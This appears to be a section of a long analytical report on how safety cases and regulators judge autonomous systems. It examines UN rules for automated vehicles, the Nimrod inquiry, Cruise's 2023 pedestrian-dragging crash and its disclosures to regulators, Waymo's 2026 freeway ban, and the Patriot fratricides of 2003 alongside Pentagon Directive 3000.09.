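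The new rules therefore rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Japan's delegate made this point to the forum, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Another reason for this approach was diplomatic, since a safety case can be used both in Europe, where authorities approve vehicles before sale, and in the United States, where makers certify their own. The carmakers' association OICA praised the texts for bridging the two systems.

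Relying on a safety case makes approval less predictable, because two authorities can read the same argument and disagree. A guidance document is meant to reduce this problem, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may not adopt it until March 2027, after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

The vote is evidence against the premise that only strong guarantees are credible. The governments that supported it, including Canada, China, Japan, the UK and the United States, were willing to approve driverless cars based on an argument much weaker than a proof. The vote fits Weld and Etzioni's original sentence much better, because the argument is still a means of showing safety that outsiders can examine.

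### Software that learns

A safety argument about one version of a program may not hold for the next. A working document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, therefore rules out letting the software in regulated safety systems keep learning while the car drives. The maker may collect data from the road and retrain the system, but the result is a new version that needs new testing and assessment. The maker must install it through the controlled update process in UN Regulation 156.

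This prevents a car from gradually becoming different from the version officials assessed. The maker must still work out how much of the old evidence applies after an update. In the construction example, a retrained network might recognise parked lorries better and fallen cones worse, so the 600 track runs would no longer settle the first sub-claim. Repeating every test after every update would be slow, but skipping tests means assuming the update had no side effects.

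Some makers now use a single AI model to turn camera images into driving decisions. The first two rows of the table are harder to separate in such a car, because it may have no separate component that reports "closure ahead". If the car enters a closed lane, investigators may be unable to tell whether it missed the cones or detected them and drove on. Japan raised these concerns in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and proposed that regulators first identify the problems and then decide whether such systems need their own requirements.

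### The Nimrod's safety case

The main objection to this method is that the carmaker writes its own safety case. A company that wants to sell a car has a strong incentive to look for evidence that the car is safe, and people who look only for supporting evidence usually find some.

This happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

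Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the search for hazards as paperwork. BAE Systems left unresolved about 40% of the hazards it had listed, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

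A good operating record had made people stop looking. Knight Capital's compliance department had also confirmed what worked without looking for what was missing.

### Three safeguards against a one-sided case

The value of having someone else check a safety case depends on the checker's effort and skill. Under the UN rules, officials review the safety case and can run their own tests. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading the reports.

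Some of the checks in the UN guidance could also become a paperwork exercise. In one proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority verifies that a maker's safety policy contains "evidence of commitment to safety" and describes how the company engages its staff in safety. A company that neglects safety could still write such a policy. Confirmatory tests are harder to satisfy with documents alone, particularly if the authority chooses the scenarios.

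Under mutual recognition, a careless authority could affect roads in other countries. When Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also applied to countries that merely receive another country's approval, Britain's delegate replied that they applied only to the country granting it.

Another safeguard is to make the author state and answer the defeaters, as in the table above. With a similar aim, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind their authors that the job is to find dangers. A maker can still list only the doubts it knows how to answer, so it helps to have outsiders look for more, as DARPA did with its red team for the HACMS aircraft.

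Road data can overturn an argument that everyone had accepted. Suppose the maker claims that its cars detect 99.9% of closures in time, but the fleet's records later show 99%. The claim is false, even if the track tests were convincing. Under UL 4600, makers should attach such measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in their safety cases.

Useful indicators can give a warning before anyone is hurt. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, the distance to the vehicle in front could be used to tell a randomly chosen crash from a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, but they came from human drivers, and a driverless car may behave differently before a crash.

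Reports also need to include how often the cars faced the situations in which they failed. Five cars entering closures in a month would be alarming if the fleet had met 50 closures, but much less so if it had met 50,000. Consumer Reports therefore wants companies to report the miles their cars drive as well as their crashes. Even with good data, this safeguard works only after the cars are on public roads, and it misses failures that the cars do not detect. Careful approval is therefore still necessary, although reports can help correct a bad decision.

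### Who checks the case in Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether to approve a driverless vehicle. The vehicle first needs type approval, for which officials will apply the UN requirements, including the safety case. It then needs a separate authorisation, for which the transport secretary must decide whether it can drive itself safely and legally. After authorisation, the act provides for independent investigation of incidents, a published annual assessment of the fleet's performance, and a regulator that can impose sanctions.

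In June 2026 the Department for Transport was still consulting on the ten safety principles that will guide authorisation. One would require cars to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks. Another would require them to recognise the limits of their design and have a plan for when they might exceed them. The department considered setting a higher standard than that of a competent and careful driver, but found no agreed definition of one and feared it would delay cars that could save lives.

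In the United States, the maker certifies that a new vehicle meets federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect. The law requires those standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. Consumer Reports warned that if NHTSA adopted safety cases without an independent assessment, they would become "unreviewed self-attestations". It suggested that the agency evaluate the safety cases itself or require outside experts to do so.

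Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their powers, because their officials deal with the cars' behaviour around schools and emergency crews. If Congress weakens those powers and leaves the maker to judge its own safety case, fewer outsiders will be able to challenge that safety case.

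NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones. It began accepting comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to do so for a year. For now, whether a company may run driverless cars depends largely on the state.

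## Two suspensions in California, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

California is the main testing ground for driverless cars in the United States, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run them. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), after a Cruise car seriously injured a woman and the company left out part of the story when it briefed officials. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after Waymo's cars kept driving into closed lanes, despite a recall that should have stopped them from doing so. Waymo reported no injuries in these incidents.

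### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials afterwards.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman stepped into a crosswalk on Fifth Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the lane of an approaching Cruise car and paused in the next lane, in front of a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars had a green light. The Cruise car's software had been tracking her for more than half a minute. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for how such a collision would affect its own lane.

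The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan, which is swerving right |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
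| 0.23 | Its left front wheel has run over her |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

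Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Once she landed in the lane, a driver would have needed at least 1.1 seconds to react and another 1.1 to brake, but would have had only 0.78 seconds. Exponent also thought the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if its software had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. Koopman, the critic of the industry's safety claims, argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact.

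The dragging is less debatable, because Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### The assumption behind the pull-over

Cruise had programmed its cars to choose a response based on how severe a collision was. The most cautious response was an emergency stop. After a less severe collision, the car would move to the outermost lane before parking, to avoid blocking traffic. This is a fallback manoeuvre like the pull-up in Auto GCAS, and it is safe only if whatever the car has hit is clear of its wheels.

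The software estimated the severity partly from the location of the impact, which it calculated from the object's last tracked position. Just before contact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and selected the pull-over, although she was in front of the car and then under it.

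A second error was in the map. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. If either piece of information had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have helped at this point, because the collision software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Its mistake was misjudging where the pedestrian was. One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software did not check for a person underneath before the car moved. A general check for faulty wheels finally stopped the car. Like a position limit at a trading firm, that check worked without identifying the problem, but it took four seconds after the car started moving.

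The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, which was too short for remote staff to intervene. Koopman suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should have waited for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. Cruise could also have kept a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing.

### What Cruise told officials

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, and Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct them. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The team did not yet know this was false. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted that the car had kept moving with the woman beneath it, and at 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to the full 45-second video. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging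 before the company met officials later that day.

In those meetings, Cruise's representatives played the full video, or tried to, but did not mention the dragging aloud because they expected officials to see it and ask. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Cruise gave reporters a shorter clip that ended before its car hit her, and after it learned more, it did not correct what it had told them.

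Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it interviewed no regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

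The DMV treated the omission as a danger in itself. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) withdrew the permit to carry the public, and a parallel order stopped driverless testing. In the testing order, the DMV wrote that Cruise's silence about the pull-over made it harder for the department to evaluate the cars and put the public at risk. An official who believes that a car stopped on impact has no reason to ask whether the rest of the fleet might drag someone. Cruise's driverless cars kept operating in San Francisco for 22 days after the crash, and the company did not recall its collision software until November.

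Cruise said that more than 5 million miles of driving showed its cars to be safer than a human benchmark in dense cities, according to Government Fleet. Chen and Shladover's comparison, which put Cruise's crash rate far above that of human Uber drivers, suggests otherwise. Even a low average crash rate would not have satisfied the DMV, which no longer trusted the company to describe its own crashes.

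### Fines, and GM's withdrawal

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to charge fares, approved a $112,500 settlement. In September NHTSA, the federal regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's early crash reports had left out the dragging. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's findings in January.

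The penalties came to about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business and move the work to driver assistance for private cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Cruise's suspension is a clear case of society rejecting an unsafe agent, but the company's end is less clear because GM might have given up on an expensive business anyway. The suspension did make it harder for Cruise to earn money in San Francisco, while the DMV let Waymo go on carrying passengers there.

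### Waymo's closed lanes in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of both episodes.

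Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said his robotaxi sped up through a construction zone while police chased it. Waymo gave him three free rides, but he wasn't sure he would use them, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo stopped freeway rides again after the May incidents and recalled 3,871 cars in June. In its filing, it blamed software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault resembles Cruise's pull-over, because a manoeuvre meant to reduce one danger led to another. The new software was supposed to recognise closures better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in a closure. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, and rides resumed over the summer.

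The incursions started again in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. It briefly drove on the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Rivers, 2026; Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

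On 11 November the DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit that bans driverless operation and testing on all California freeways. The DMV's spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

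To get its access back, Waymo must show that its corrections work. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it by 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November Waymo had no permanent remedy for that problem and was keeping the cars off freeways instead.

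### How freeway driving could be an imminent hazard

Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that record comes from surface streets and does not show how safe they are on freeways, where higher speeds make a late reaction far more serious. With the same reaction time and braking, a car that stops in 26 metres from 50 km/h needs about 99 metres from 65 mph (105 km/h). It must therefore recognise a freeway closure from much farther away to avoid hitting people on foot beyond the cones.

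The absence of injuries is also weak evidence because there have been so few incidents. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 incidents of October and November, but by the exact form of the rule of three, that record is still consistent with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year, so the record cannot rule out about 24 injuries a year. The true number may be far lower, but the 11 incidents provide less evidence than 11 independent trials would, because three cars that follow the same software into the same closure are closer to one trial than to three.

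A danger of that size would barely show in Waymo's overall figures. The company drives about 208 million miles a year, so 24 more injury crashes would raise its rate from 0.67 to 0.78 per million miles, still 79% below the human benchmark. The average can be excellent even if the cars handle one rare situation badly, and a regulator can restrict driving in that situation without disputing the average.

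The DMV argued mainly that the incursions had recurred after an earlier restriction and a repair. Before June, Waymo could say that it had found the cause and would fix it, but by November that assurance had failed. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company describing the new recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

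Federal regulators are investigating whether another Waymo repair, a software update from late 2025, failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened the inquiry in November after numerous such incidents, and it covers nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

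The case against the ban is that the DMV didn't compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Hundreds of people die each year in American work-zone crashes, nearly all of which involve human drivers. The published figures also don't include how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. If the cars enter one closure in 10,000, they may do better than people. Waymo is the obvious source for the missing figure, and the conditions for its return give it a reason to provide it.

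### Why Cruise lost more

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | One pedestrian, severe | None reported in closed freeway lanes |
| Recurrence after a fix | No; first pedestrian injury in over 5 million miles | Yes; 11 incidents after the June recall |
| Candour | DMV found that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging | No such finding; Waymo described the incidents in recall filings |
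| Sanction | All driverless operation in California | Driverless operation on California freeways |
| Return | No set date | When Waymo shows that its corrections work |

Waymo had a worse record of repeated failures than Cruise but received the milder sanction, plausibly because it was more candid. A regulator needs to trust a company's reports to limit a ban to the conditions in which the cars fail, because otherwise it has no good way to decide where they are still safe. But two cases can't settle this, since Cruise's car had also maimed someone, and the company might have lost its permits over a severe enough injury even if it had disclosed everything.

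In November 2025 the DMV had approved an expansion of Waymo's territory covering the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), so the agency was not hostile to the company.

The 2026 ban fits Weld and Etzioni's claim better than Cruise's collapse does. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways after a failure, brought them back with a safeguard, and lost access when the safeguard did not work. The ban covered only freeways, where the evidence of safety had failed.

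### Safety, jobs and local control

Cities have little power over robotaxis in California, because the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission issue the permits. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco over the city's objections. When the DMV suspended Cruise two months later, the city attorney, David Chiu, applauded and again asked the commission to reverse the expansion. His office noted that the city had wanted driverless cars to meet safety requirements first (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023)). Better safety evidence could satisfy that request, but it would not settle who should decide how many robotaxis a city has.

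New state rules in 2026 gave local officials part of what they wanted. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue "notices of noncompliance" to companies whose cars break traffic laws, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The Robot Report adds that local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area and that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. These powers deal with cars that get in the way of a fire engine or a police line, but they do not let a city refuse the service.

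Unions have jobs at stake but often argue from safety. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the California Teamsters, who represent many professional drivers, have demanded that the state revoke Waymo's licence, citing a "growing list of red flags". The DMV acted on some of the same failures, and the union's interest in jobs does not make its safety concerns false. But a safer robotaxi would threaten drivers' jobs at least as much as a dangerous one, so fixing the software would not remove the union's reason to oppose robotaxis.

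Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November. This share mostly reflects how much Waymo drives. According to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but its crash rate per mile has been falling.

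The conflict over jobs is clearer with lorries. California's rules have long kept driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds off its roads, and labour groups have repeatedly backed bills to restrict or ban them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one of these bills, and in April 2025 the DMV published draft rules that would allow driverless lorries, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. Weld and Etzioni's prediction does not cover this opposition, because drivers would still object to losing their jobs even if there were a credible means of making the lorries safe.

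## Patriot missiles and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the weapons never hit the wrong target. Better engineering would not satisfy them, just as it would not satisfy lorry drivers who fear for their jobs. Others object because of targeting errors. Some of the best evidence on such errors comes from Patriot, an American air-defence system that can select a target and fire without an operator's order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen.

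A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the tracks of approaching objects. The computer classifies each track as an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how crews used these modes. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies found its automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too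 fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly at them. Their equipment sent a signal requesting identification and received no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

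The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that several safeguards had failed at once.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Rules for classifying missiles | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Encrypted identification signal (Mode 4) | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the crew did not know about |
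| Unencrypted identification signal (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| The crew's judgement | They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

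The inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But if the threat had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedure, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody was disciplined. The procedure wrongly assumed that a friendly aircraft would answer when asked to identify itself.

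### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers onto standby, so a launcher could not fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that his last email home had described avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused the Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

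US Central Command gave a different account of the first step, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, in which a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries reported a missile and that the command centre then ordered one of them to launch status. Hawley's version is plausible because other Patriot crews also saw missiles on their screens that weren't there. In both accounts, the launch followed an order from a person.

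That order came through the safeguard commanders had added after the first accident. The officer had the authority to prevent a launch, but he misunderstood the state of the system and caused one.

The US Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, then forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017. The withdrawal of permission fits Weld and Etzioni's claim, but the rejection was limited, because the Army kept Patriot in service and worked on its training and controls.

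### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did well against the ballistic missiles it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, or roughly 4,600 for each missile.

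Suppose the computer recognises every real missile but mistakes a fraction f of friendly flights for missiles. The share of its alarms that are false is

41,000f / (41,000f + 9)

The table shows the result for several error rates. The last column keeps the same number of flights but assumes 900 enemy missiles.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false, 9 missiles | Share of alarms that are false, 900 missiles |
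|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |

Even if a computer correctly identified 99.9% of friendly flights, four out of five of its alarms would be false in a campaign like that of 2003. During a massive missile attack, about 96% of its alarms would be correct. The Defense Science Board similarly criticized the real Patriot system's largely automatic procedures as suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

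Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements, including those two, so 18% hit the wrong target. The error rate per observation was lower than the rate per flight, because as many as 60 batteries could track the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. With two million observations, one mistake per million would account for both losses.

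Engineers would struggle to demonstrate such a low rate in advance. By the rule of three, they would need 300,000 flights without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 flight in 100,000 causes one. That is about seven times the number of flights in the whole campaign.

Identification signals are supposed to remove most of the false alarms. For example, if 1 friendly flight in 500 looked like a missile, 82 of 41,000 flights would. If 1 aircraft in 100 failed to answer, regardless of its flight path, about one of those 82 would be in danger. If 1 in 10 failed to answer, about eight would be. A second signal that also failed 1 time in 10 would bring the number back down to about one, but only if the two failed independently, and a power failure could disable both.

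The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### Crews who trusted the machine too much

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. An investigator who read it after the war told him it had predicted everything that happened.

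The Army had drawn the wrong lesson from its apparent success in 1991. It shortened operators' training and gave the crews less experienced people, on the common assumption that a more automated system needs less human skill. Hawley argues that it often needs more, because an operator who has to overrule a computer must understand how it reaches its results and recognise the unusual case in which it is wrong. Patriot crews mostly practised fixed drills, which taught them to recognise threats but gave them little practice in identifying false alarms.

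Watching a machine is also difficult. After the accidents, an Army general asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks nobody can stay alert for that long while nothing happens. Operators who are not actively controlling a system take longer to notice a problem, and longer still to work out what to do. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated system. US law had long required "positive human control" of such defences, but in his experience this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

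Trust in a machine can be justified. F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS, which takes the controls to prevent a crash, after seeing it save lives with few false alarms. Patriot crews were told to trust their system although they had little chance to see whether it was reliable.

The Army later changed the training so that crews practise questioning the computer's classifications, and it increased oversight of the decision to fire. Even so, Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script. He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

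### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive does not ban autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also does not ban semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

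US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by deciding where and when to activate a weapon and what it may attack, so a person need not approve each shot. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for more input. The controls must make clear which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. That requirement addresses the misunderstanding behind the F/A-18's loss.

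Weapons must also pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The directive defines failure broadly enough to include human error, jamming and decoys. It also says that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. They check the plans for testing at the first review and the results at the second. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, that is, if the operating assumptions φ no longer match those the Pentagon approved.

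However, weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massive attacks need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's missile defence appears to fit this description, so the review might not cover a new system with the same weaknesses. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

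Outsiders can read the directive but can't easily tell how well it works. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive may have discouraged proposals that would have needed review, or the exemptions may have covered everything the Pentagon wanted to build. Without published reviews, the policy is at best a partial example of a credible means of safety.

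### Testing against an enemy who adapts

A driverless car's crash record helps predict its safety because future traffic will mostly resemble today's. Other drivers make mistakes, but they rarely study the car's software for weaknesses, whereas an enemy has every reason to study an autonomous weapon's.

Suppose a weapon identifies military vehicles from camera images, and a certain paint pattern makes it mistake a lorry full of civilians for a rocket launcher. If the pattern appears in 1 of every 10,000 test images, the weapon passes with an error rate of 0.01%. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every civilian lorry in a town, raising the error rate there to 100%. The test result was accurate, but only for images that nobody had chosen in order to cause a mistake.

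Testing also takes time. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, which takes 60 days at 50 trials a day. An enemy who changes decoys every month will always be ahead of them. To address this, the Department of Defense requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, but a quick change leaves less time to find out what else it has affected.

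Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary in a letter that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into attacking friendly troops or local civilians. A host country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger.

Proof could help with parts of the problem. The HACMS programme showed that verified software can keep attackers away from an aircraft's controls, and a monitor can enforce limits on where a weapon may fire. Neither method can establish that the vehicle in the picture is a rocket launcher. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, proposes certifying weapons before the government signs a contract. It argues that brittleness and vulnerability to attack come from design choices, which operators can do little about once the weapon is in use.

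### Speed over caution in 2026

Senator Gallego was responding to NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from careful governance to rapid adoption. But the memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, with rigorous testing throughout, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

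On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

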